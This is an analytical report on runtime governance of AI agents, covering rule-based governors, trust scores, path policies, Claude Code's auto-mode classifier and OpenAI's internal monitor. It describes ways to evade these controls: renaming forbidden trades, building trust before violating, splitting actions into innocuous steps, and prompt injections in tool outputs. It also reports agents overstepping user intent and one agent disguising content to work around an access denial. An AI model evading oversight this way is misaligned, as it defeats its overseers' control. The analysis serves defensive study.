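A filter also can't make an agent act. The institution keeps a list of each agent's obligations, but if a buyer who owes a payment sends no message, the governor has nothing to check. Ceballos and colleagues point out that their software can't force an agent to act, move it to another room or shut it down, so one absent or stalled agent can hold up everyone else. They propose a dispatcher that invites another agent to take the missing role or creates a new one. That helps when the missing agent is one of the institution's own staff, but not when it is a buyer who won't pay.

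### Preventing a violation or punishing it

*Governing Governance* (King, 2016) is about how people make laws and contracts. It distinguishes hard constraints, which nobody can violate, from soft ones, which an agent can break and then face a penalty. The procedure for passing a law is a hard constraint, because a government that skips it has not passed a law at all. If the government follows the procedure, it can still pass a law that violates a human rights treaty, but the treaty is a soft constraint and the government may be punished for breaking it.

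The $400 limit on Dana's purchasing agent is a hard constraint if the payment service rejects larger payments. A supplier's promise to deliver by Friday is a soft constraint because software can't force the supplier to keep it.

Prevention requires a check that recognises the violation in advance and a channel that the agent can't avoid. Punishment requires neither, but somebody has to discover the violation and the penalty has to be large enough to deter it. Suppose a supplier makes an extra $500 by selling used laptops as new, keeps the money either way, and expects to be caught one time in four. The penalty has to exceed $2,000 before cheating loses money on average. The supplier also has to bear the penalty itself, rather than its software. Cutting an agent's permissions after a violation still makes sense, but more to prevent the next violation than to deter it.

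The advantage of soft constraints is that they allow exceptions. If the last hotel room in Lisbon costs $450, a hard limit below that leaves Dana without a room. A soft limit would let the agent book it and explain why afterwards, but a hijacked agent could use the same freedom to steal.

### Governance-as-a-Service

*Governance-as-a-Service* (Gaurav, Heikkonen and Chaudhary, 2025) combines prevention with punishment in a rule-based governor for language-model agents. The governor intercepts each action before it takes effect, checks it against human-written rules, decides whether to allow it, and logs the decision. It doesn't need access to the agent's model or instructions, or the agent's cooperation.

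Each rule has a pattern to look for, a severity between 0 and 1, and one of three types. The examples come from the researchers' test on agents that trade shares.

- Coercive rules are meant to be absolute. An agent may not put more than 5% of its net equity into one position, buy when it has less than $500 in cash, or sell shares it doesn't own.
- Normative rules produce warnings. An agent should not trade the same share more than 50 times a day.
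- Mimetic rules describe good practice. An agent should not buy a share that a standard indicator marks as having risen too fast, or sell one that has fallen too fast.

The governor also gives every agent a Trust Factor, which falls when the agent breaks a rule and recovers slowly as it behaves well. With the weights that the appendix recommends for trading, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is:

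Trust Factor = 1 − (0.9 × coercive violations + 0.4 × normative violations + 0.2 × mimetic violations + 0.6 × severity) / number of actions

"Severity" here is the sum of the severities of all past violations, with recent ones counting for more. If an agent's first violation comes on its twentieth trade and breaks a coercive rule with a severity of 0.9, its Trust Factor falls from 1 to 0.93.

The Trust Factor determines how harshly the governor responds to the next violation. Each deployer chooses the boundaries between high, medium and low trust.

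| Agent's trust | Breaks a coercive rule | Breaks a normative rule | Breaks a mimetic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Warn and lower trust | Allow and notify | No penalty |
| Medium | Block and lower trust | Warn | Minor warning |
| Low | Block, perhaps call a person | Block, perhaps call a person | Block, perhaps call a person |

The top left cell contradicts the main text, where the governor blocks every coercive violation however high the agent's Trust Factor is. The difference matters because the formula divides by the number of actions, so one violation lowers the Trust Factor of an agent with 1,000 clean trades by only about 0.001. If high trust meant anything above 0.7, that agent could make about 490 forbidden trades in a row, with only warnings, before the governor started to block them. An attacker could exploit this by building up trust first, so a company using the system should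 follow the main text.

The main text also gives a different formula, which subtracts the severity term without dividing it by the number of actions. With that formula, the same violation after 1,000 clean trades lowers the score by about 0.54.

### How the governor did in tests

Gaurav and colleagues ran agents on three open models: Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. The trading agents used historical market data. In the last of three simulations, the researchers inserted trades that broke the rules.

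| Trading simulation | Allowed | Blocked | Warned or sent to a person | Average Trust Factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No governor | All | 0 | 0 | 0.727 |
| Governor | 9 | 33 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Governor and inserted violations | 7 | 693 | 10 | 0.639 |

All 33 trades blocked in the second simulation broke the 5% limit. The results are good evidence that a program can enforce a numerical limit, though there was little doubt about that already. They are weaker evidence that the agents remained useful. The paper claims that the governor maintained throughput and helped improve the balance of risk and reward, but the governor blocked nearly four in five of the trader's trades, and the paper gives no profit figures to support the second claim.

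The Trust Factor fell by only 0.054 when the governor blocked 33 of 42 trades, a drop that Gaurav and colleagues consider proportionate. But an agent with that record would score below 0.30 under the formula above, so the experiment must have used different weights or a different calculation.

In the second test, teams of agents wrote essays on controversial topics. None of the essays met the rules without a governor, and one (6.7%) did with a governor. The governor could detect a bad essay but couldn't improve it. The average Trust Factors for essays ranged from 1.325 to 2.275, although the score can't exceed 1 according to the appendix.

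Some of the essay rules are also poorly suited to pattern matching. One forbids invented facts, and it is hard to see how a pattern could recognise them. Another, which the paper prints in full, forbids hate speech by searching for "racist", "hate" or "discriminate". An essay arguing that employers must not discriminate would break this rule. So would any essay containing "whatever", if the program also matches "hate" inside longer words.

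In one comparison, the governor missed 10% of harmful actions, OpenAI's moderation service missed 15%, and a list of banned words missed 30%. Of the actions the governor blocked, 5% were harmless. The comparison favours the governor because the moderation service is designed to detect content such as hate and violence and isn't designed to flag an oversized trade.

In the most informative test, the researchers attacked the governor itself. They wrote 100 inputs of each of three kinds and tried them before and after patching the rules.

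| Attack | Got through at first | Got through after the patches |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hiding a harmful request inside a harmless one | 40% | 10% |
| Renaming a forbidden act, such as "short exposure" for a short sale | 35% | 15% |
| Promising to comply, then not complying | 50% | 20% |

Since the patches were a response to these same attacks, new ones would probably do better than the last column suggests.

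### Rules about sequences of actions

Every rule in Governance-as-a-Service checks one action at a time, alongside the agent's record of violations. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that the violations companies worry about most are often sequences of actions that are harmless separately. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a customer's record and to email someone outside the company, but if it does the first and then the second, it may be leaking the customer's data. Its record of violations won't reveal this, because neither step is a violation.

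Electronic institutions could deal with this, because whether a message was valid depended on the messages before it. But their designers had to draw every permitted conversation in advance. An agent built on a language model may take a different route each time it does the same task, and some routes have thousands of steps. Kaptein and colleagues therefore leave the routes open and write policies that judge the next step in light of the earlier ones. They define a policy as a function:

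π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- A is the agent's identity, along with registered details such as its purpose and owner.
- P is the path so far, the list of steps the agent has completed, with the type, input and output of each.
- s* is the action the agent proposes to take next.
- Σ is what the governor knows about all the company's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.

The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. The same inputs must give the same result, so an auditor can later reproduce any decision.

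Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It returns 0 if the agent has permission for that type of action and 1 if it doesn't, whatever the agent did before. An instruction in a prompt makes some paths less likely without evaluating any of them, so it is not a policy in this sense.

One of the paper's examples is a policy against data leaks. The governor remembers the most sensitive data the agent has read during the task. When the agent tries to send something outside the company, the policy divides that level by the highest level on the scale. Suppose the scale runs to 4 and customer records are at level 3:

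| Step | Proposed action | Most sensitive data read so far | Score | Possible response |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | Email a hotel | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| 2 | Read a customer's record | 0 | 0 | Allow |
| 3 | Email the hotel again | 3 | 0.75 | Ask a person |

The two emails could have identical text. The governor doesn't need to reread the whole path at each step, because it can apply this policy using a single stored number.

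Such a policy can also be crude. It would flag the third step even if the email had nothing to do with the record. It would also repeatedly flag an agent that answers customers' questions, because that agent's job is to read records and then write to people outside the company. A better policy would check whether the recipient is the customer whose record the agent read, but somebody has to anticipate that case and write the rule.

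Small gaps in a definition matter too. Another example policy requires a person's approval before a high-risk agent takes any external action, but it checks only whether an approval appears somewhere in the path. Once Dana approved one email, the agent could send any number of others during the same task. To prevent this, each approval would have to name the email it covers.

Some violations involve several agents. For example, a bank may have to stop its advisers from telling its traders about pending deals. If an adviser's agent reads the deal data and then gives a task to a trading agent, both agents may have stayed within their own permissions. A policy can detect this only through the shared information in Σ. Kaptein and colleagues have not settled how much of an agent's history should pass to the agent it delegates work to, and they don't extend the method to agents from different companies.

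The governor combines the scores from all its policies into the chance that the action violates at least one of them:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)

Two policies that return 0.3 and 0.2 give a combined score of 0.44. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give 0.64, which might be enough to block an action that no policy would block on its own. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so it counts a fact twice when two policies respond to it.

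Deployers set the scores at which the governor allows, pauses or blocks an action. A governor that blocked everything would never permit a violation, so Kaptein and colleagues set the goal as getting the most useful work done while keeping expected violations within a fixed limit. That is a better standard than the number of blocked actions, but it requires scores that are real probabilities. Their working example, a system from Kyvvu, a company where two of the researchers work, currently treats the scores as rough measures of seriousness. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how many leaks these policies would catch or how much ordinary work they would interrupt.

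### Whether governance improves an agent's work

Companies often put rules in an agent's instructions because this is easier than building a governor. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tested whether that makes agents better at their jobs. They condensed a governance framework of their own into about 5,200 characters of procedure and put it in front of each task. The tasks came from CHI-Bench, a set of 75 simulated healthcare cases that an agent handles using 87 tools and a long handbook. In a third of them, the agent has to seek an insurer's approval for treatment. These are the success rates on those 25 cases:

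| Model | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 32% |
| Kimi 2.7-code | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 20% | 16% |

For Gemini and Kimi, five cases went from failure to success and none went the other way, so the improvement is probably real. But the samples are small, and the results didn't carry over to other work. When Gemini reviewed requests for care on the insurer's behalf, the procedure lowered its average score by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Sol went from six successes to two on 24 cases of managing patients' care.

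A less capable model, a version of Qwen with 35 billion parameters, completed 2 of 20 cases without the procedure and 1 of 20 with it. It completed 4 of 20 when the researchers replaced the procedure with one sentence telling it to reread every change it made and confirm that the change had been saved. These numbers are too low to establish much. The open models' most common failure was moving on without checking that an action had worked, so a plausible explanation is that the sentence helped by requiring that check, while the long procedure distracted the model from the task.

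Specific instructions worked better than general ones. When Johnson and Naimi gave Opus 4.8 a description of what each case needed to be complete, based on the case's own policy and published standards, its success rate on insurance approvals rose to 68%.

These experiments did not test a governor, because nothing stopped an agent from ignoring the procedure. They also measured how many cases the agents completed, not how many rules they broke. A good governor could reduce violations without raising the success rate, and might even lower it. The results are still evidence that adding more rules to a prompt can do harm.

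Some rules seem worth enforcing in software. A governor could stop an agent from closing a case until it has reread its changes, which is a simple rule about the sequence of steps the agent takes. In some insurance cases, a tool recommended submitting a request even though the file contained a fact that ruled it out. One model overrode the tool every time, and another followed it every time, even after the researchers gave it explicit permission to disagree. If the disqualifying fact is in a known field of the file, a program can block the submission whichever model is handling the case.

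### What fixed rules can decide

The best argument for fixed rules is that they are predictable. A company can test a rule before using it, and can show a customer or regulator exactly why the rule blocked an action. This is harder with a gatekeeper that relies on a model's judgement, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks a coding agent's actions before they run.

Fixed rules can be vulnerable to persuasion, despite their reputation, and the attacks on Governance-as-a-Service show that this depends on what the rule checks. Calling a short sale a "short exposure" got it past the governor because the rule matched words. Renaming the sale wouldn't have worked if the rule had compared the number of shares in the order with the number in the account. A rule resists persuasion when it checks an amount, a recipient or an account balance, provided that the agent can't alter that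 information.

Rules are weakest against actions that their writers did not foresee. A company can instead forbid everything it hasn't explicitly allowed, as electronic institutions did. That suits a purchasing agent with five tools, but it suits a coding agent much less well, because permission to run code covers almost anything a computer can do. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent could write a script that sends email directly, and the governor would see only one step, "run script". They suggest running such scripts in a closed environment that presents each operation to the governor separately. Their framework also assumes that agents are not trying to evade the governor. An agent that could see its own scores might learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low.

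Vague standards are also hard to turn into fixed rules. Dana's company may want its agent to choose a "reasonable" hotel, but a program can only check measurable limits, such as a price below $400 and a rating of at least three stars. Those limits would reject a good $410 room next to the conference and accept a $390 room two hours away. Adding a maximum distance would exclude the second room, but it would also reject some reasonable hotels just outside the limit.

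Each fix also adds maintenance work. Gaurav and colleagues recommend trying new rules in a test environment first, because one overly broad pattern can block work everywhere. Kaptein and colleagues suggest logging a new policy's decisions for a while before letting it block anything, and recording which version was in force at each step. A company also has to decide what happens when the governor fails. Kaptein and colleagues advise stopping the agents wherever regulation requires guarantees, so in those settings a governor fault halts all the work it oversees.

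## Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before it runs

When fixed rules fit poorly, as they do with coding agents, a language model can judge each action instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files, runs commands and uses the network from a developer's computer. In its auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, allows or blocks the riskier actions before they run.

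Before auto mode, Claude Code asked developers for approval before it changed a file or ran a command, and they got used to saying yes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It calls this habit approval fatigue, which Reid and colleagues call consent fatigue. By August 2026 the acceptance rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

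Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that developers are careless. But many developers also turned off some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had either used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer).

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a compromise between constant prompts and no checks. In August it became the default on three subscription plans. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), while scripted runs still started with manual approval.

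### One command through the gatekeeper

Suppose a developer at Dana's company asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", an example Anthropic gives from its internal incident log. A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. It can be local, on the developer's own computer, or remote, on a server shared with colleagues.

The agent begins by listing the branches. This changes nothing, so it runs without a check. The agent could also edit files in the project folder without a check, apart from a few protected ones such as Claude Code's own configuration. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can review them through version control, and because checking them would slow down routine work.

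The agent then writes a command that deletes every remote branch whose name matches a pattern. The developer's rules apply first. A deny rule would block the command and an ask rule would bring up a prompt, whatever the classifier would decide. A narrow allow rule, such as one for running the project's tests, lets matching commands run. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

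No rule covers the deletion, so it goes to the classifier. In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, the classifier works in two stages. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage. If an action is flagged, the same model receives the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, some exceptions, and guidance on what counts as the user's permission. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Here the request was vague, the deletion is hard to undo, and the developer may have meant only local branches, so the classifier should block the command. In a similar example from Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, "clean up the repo" does not authorise the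 agent to overwrite shared history with a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. A rule against sending data outside the company's trusted systems applies even if the user asks the agent to send it.

The agent receives the refusal as the result of its command, along with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask which remote ones the developer meant. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer to approve actions, and auto mode resumes once the developer approves one.

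Anthropic has changed parts of this since March. In most sessions, the classifier now scores each action for severity, and the agent sees only "Blocked by classifier" instead of a written reason, which gives it less to go on when it looks for an alternative. The limit on refusals is also weaker now in scripted runs, where nobody is present to answer a prompt. The March version ended the run when the agent reached the limit. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the blocked action still doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so an agent determined to do something harmful can keep trying variations.

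If the agent tells a sub-agent to delete forty remote branches, the sub-agent's transcript shows that instruction where the user's message would normally be, and the deletion looks authorised. So the classifier checks the instruction before the sub-agent starts. It then checks each of the sub-agent's actions, and reviews the whole history at the end in case the sub-agent started following a hidden instruction partway through. This last review comes after the actions have already happened, and if it finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the sub-agent's results but still passes them on.

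### What the classifier does not see

The classifier reads the developer's messages, the agent's tool calls and, in current versions, the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's messages and reasoning, as well as whatever the agent's tools return, such as the contents of files and web pages.

Anthropic withholds the agent's words because they could lead the classifier to make a bad decision. An agent trying to delete the branches might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, or that the branches were definitely its own.

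Tool outputs can carry prompt injections. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent tries to obey. The classifier never reads the file. It sees only an attempt to send passwords to an address the developer never mentioned, which is reason enough to block it. A separate program scans tool outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious ones.

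Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs on a set of overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user wanted while trying to help. The classifier did worse when it could read the agent's messages and the tool outputs. It missed the fewest overeager actions when it could read only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Because the check judges only actions, an agent also gains nothing by disguising its intentions in its reasoning. But the check misses a bad plan if the actions look harmless and only the reasoning reveals it. A monitor that reads the chain of thought could detect such a plan. OpenAI uses one to review its coding agents' sessions after they end.

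The drawback is that the classifier lacks some context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. If the agent tries to delete a folder whose name appears only in an earlier command's output, the classifier cannot identify the folder, so a rule now blocks forced deletions of this kind until the agent writes out the full path. Claude Code also shortens long conversations, and if it removes the developer's message that said "don't push", the classifier no longer receives that instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must always hold.

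Anthropic has restored some of the classifier's context by having Claude Code collect facts itself, without relying on the agent's account. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. Anthropic also describes checking whether a destination is public or private before the agent sends code there.

Such additions don't help when the danger is inside a program that the command runs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", a common command that runs whatever steps a project's Makefile lists under "clean". It deletes temporary files in one project, but the source code and its history in another. A classifier given only the command receives the same text in both cases.

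Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request leads the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. The researchers compared auto mode with Caper, their own gatekeeper, which first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace. A model then reads a short report of what the command did and decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. Both ran inside Claude Code with the same agent.

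| Gatekeeper in Claude Code | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so these are not results for the product Anthropic ships. They also designed the tasks and the winning system. But the difference is far too large to be chance, and a better classifier model would still receive the same text for both twins.

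Their other tests partly support Anthropic's decision to withhold the conversation. In a separate setup, a model that read the whole dialogue, including tool outputs, but had no report of the command's effects allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. A model that read only the command and the report allowed harm in 1.0% and blocked none of the twins. Evidence of what the command did was more useful than the conversation.

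A trial run can't undo anything that leaves the computer, so Caper runs with the network disconnected. A malicious program could also detect the trial and behave well until it ended, or put text in its output to influence the model that reads the report.

### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 real requests from its employees' work with Claude Code, used to measure false alarms; 52 real overeager actions; and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

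| | Harmless requests blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also dismisses some correct alarms, so the miss rates more than double. Anthropic accepted this because a check that blocked one harmless request in twelve would bring back the interruptions it was meant to remove. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 200 requests has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent, though it usually only has to retry.

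Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most important of these figures because the actions came from real work. However, it is based on only nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% interval for the miss rate on overeager actions runs from about 9% to 30%. Narrowing that to within three percentage points of 17% would take about 600 cases. The first-stage figure of 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs.

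The set has two other problems that more cases of the same kind would not fix. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, so the miss rate on new cases may be somewhat higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) as permission to force-push, or assumed that approval of an earlier, similar action covered the new one. Changes to the instructions fixed this but did more harm than good overall.

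Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic says auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every permission prompt carefully. By August, the company had evidence on how carefully people read these prompts.

### Testers and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment, where they approved or refused Claude Code's requests. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the command shown in one request with a clearly dangerous one. Approving it did no damage. The researchers also gave the same dangerous commands to auto mode.

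The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them blocked a command, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The right-hand columns suggest that a person will rarely catch what the classifier misses. The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Their block rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

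The testers were probably less careful than developers at work. The code wasn't theirs, and they could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. A developer who sees her company's customer database named in a deletion command has a reason to stop that the testers didn't have. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The commands they saw were also obviously dangerous, whereas an overeager action in real work usually looks like a sensible next step, so a developer might find it harder to spot.

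The same doubts apply to auto mode's 89%. Classifiers also catch obvious dangers more easily, and this result is little evidence of how well auto mode handles the questions of consent that caused most of its misses in March. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the study used. If there were only a few dozen, the 1,053 trials are much weaker evidence about the classifier than about the people. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode blocked safe commands in the study.

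Evidence from real developers also favors auto mode but is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the developers chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. If they followed that advice, the manual sessions involved riskier work.

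The evidence is enough to conclude that people who answer dozens of prompts in a session are poor at screening actions, and that auto mode probably catches obvious dangers more reliably than they do. It does not show that auto mode is better than a developer who stops to read one important command. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since it sells the agent and reports that auto mode's users on business plans complete about 25% more pull requests.

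Anthropic also paid for outside tests with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Some of the attacks were ones Anthropic had never seen, which makes the improvement more convincing. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack agents through hidden instructions, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the classifier had almost nothing to catch, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with all checks turned off. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes later small trials in which researchers got past the classifier, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

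### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the worst published results for auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, delete stored files, restart services or remove branches. Each request made the user's goal clear but left the exact target, the number of things affected or the level of risk unclear. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the unauthorised actions. The classifier missed 70.3% of those that reached it.

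The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Ji and colleagues report their main results as percentages, which together imply these counts:

| What happened | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ran without reaching the classifier | 51 | 42 |
| Classifier allowed it | 64 | 47 |
| Classifier blocked it | 27 | 22 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

Almost half of the blocks were therefore mistakes. The classifier blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it checked, compared with 0.4% of harmless requests in Anthropic's test.

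The 93 actions in the top row were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier doesn't check. The test systems kept their records in such files. When an agent couldn't find the command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the record instead, with the same effect. This is why auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions in that group of tasks. Anthropic's argument that developers can review edits later is much weaker when a file controls a live system, because the damage may happen before anyone reviews the edit. Many companies manage their servers through files of this kind, so the gap also exists outside the test, although the test made it unusually large.

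This gap explains only the difference between 81% and 70.3%. Most of the remaining difference, between 70.3% and Anthropic's 17%, probably comes from how each team chose its cases and decided which actions were bad.

| | Anthropic's overeager actions | The stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the cases | Real sessions by employees | Invented tasks, all with ambiguous requests |
| What made an action bad | Someone refused it or flagged it later | It touched something outside a fixed list |
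| Number of bad actions | 52 | 142, of which 91 reached the classifier |
| Missed by the classifier | 17% | 70.3% |

In the stress test, every task had a hidden list of what the agent was allowed to change. In one, the agent could cancel the job "job-prod-4812-a" but had to leave "job-prod-4812-s" alone. Cancelling the wrong one counted as a violation even if the mistake was minor and the user might never have noticed. The stress test therefore includes many small violations that would rarely have entered Anthropic's set, which contains only actions that somebody objected to. Its tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, which makes violations much more common than in ordinary work.

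The classifier had no access to the list or to the tool outputs that might have shown whose job was whose, so it had to guess from the command. Ji and colleagues found that it rarely flagged the deletion of a single branch belonging to someone else, but scrutinised commands more closely when they deleted several at once. This suggests that its decisions depended more on how drastic a command looked than on whether the user had authorised that particular target. When the tasks moved from test systems to production systems, which real customers use, the classifier blocked more actions of both kinds, authorised and unauthorised. It wrongly blocked 34.8% of authorised actions, up from 9.2%, and still missed 74.7% of unauthorised ones.

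The labels seem sound. A Claude model assigned them by comparing each action with the list, and they closely matched people's labels on a sample of 50. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%. The larger limits are that each request ran once, with a single agent model, on the version of auto mode available in April.

Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests measure different work. A developer who names exact targets will probably see a result closer to Anthropic's figure, while one who gives vague orders about shared systems could see a much worse one. Anthropic has since added rules that address some of these cases, including one against deleting resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. The classifier now runs by default on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. Ordinary edits inside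 the project folder still skip the check.

For risky actions that may well be authorised, Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm instead of refusing outright. This would bring back some of the prompts that people approve without reading, but it might still work if the prompts were rare. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. Users must reject some of those plans because of the software's design rather than its safety, but the rejections show that developers do read a question when it seems worth answering.

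## OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI's monitor of the coding agents that its own staff use reads everything, including the chain of thought, but only after the session has ended. Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, acts before a command runs, and Anthropic withholds the agent's reasoning from it.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes the system that OpenAI disclosed in March. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives a session's full transcript, which contains every message, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It looks for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of the session's end, it assigns a category and a severity, and passes suspicious cases to people.

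These agents need watching partly because they can read the documentation and code behind OpenAI's safeguards, and could try to change them. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into steps so small that none looked wrong, then switched to a permitted method. A gatekeeper that judged each step alone might have allowed them all, but a monitor with the whole transcript could detect their combined effect. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this behavior. Rewriting the instructions made such cases rarer but did not eliminate them.

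The drawback is delay. If a session lasts ten hours, people may not learn what the agent did in the first minute until ten and a half hours later.

### A thousand alerts and an unknown miss rate

By March, OpenAI had run the monitor for five months on tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, and many of those were tests by staff. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own goal.

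That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate properly. If there were 20 million sessions, at most one in 20,000 led to a moderate alert, while a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have produced 20,000 alerts. A monitor that raises so few alerts may well miss more misbehavior, as Anthropic found when it added a second stage to its classifier.

OpenAI's main evidence against a high miss rate is that the monitor flagged every case that employees reported on their own. It also found cases that nobody had reported. Both statements could be true of a monitor that missed half of all bad sessions, as these invented figures show:

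| | Monitor flagged | Monitor missed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| An employee reported it | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| No employee reported it | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

OpenAI could count every number in this table except the 50 misses and the totals that include them.

Employees mostly notice an agent that breaks something or leaves an obvious trace, and those cases are probably easy for a monitor to catch too. Their reports are therefore much less useful than a random sample of the bad sessions would be. With a random sample, catching 30 out of 30 would be good evidence that the miss rate was below about 10%. The absence of any alert at the highest level is similarly weak evidence, because it could mean that no agent schemed, that the monitor missed one that did, or that the monitor graded the case too low.

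OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real work without more targeted tests. In one such test, where an agent tried to sabotage changes to code, the monitor performed perfectly, but OpenAI says the test was easier than real work in several respects.

A monitor also misses every session it never receives. In March, OpenAI said less than 0.1% of coding traffic was outside its monitor's coverage. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that the system covered only about 75% to 94% of traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. Both figures can be right, because OpenAI's is for coding traffic and METR's is for agent traffic from the stronger models. Coverage matters as much as accuracy. A monitor that reads 75% of sessions and catches 80% of the bad ones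 it reads will catch only 60% of all bad sessions if they are equally common in the unread quarter, and fewer if they are more common there.

### What OpenAI changed after the summer of 2026

OpenAI's first change addressed the delay. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff tried out a model built for very long tasks and saw failures that earlier tests had not caught. The company paused access, added a monitor that follows the whole session as it develops, and then restored access to a limited group. The new monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if it was a false alarm.

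A monitor that can pause a session prevents some harm, but it relies on the user's judgement when it pauses. If most pauses are false alarms, users may start dismissing them as quickly as Claude Code's users approved its prompts.

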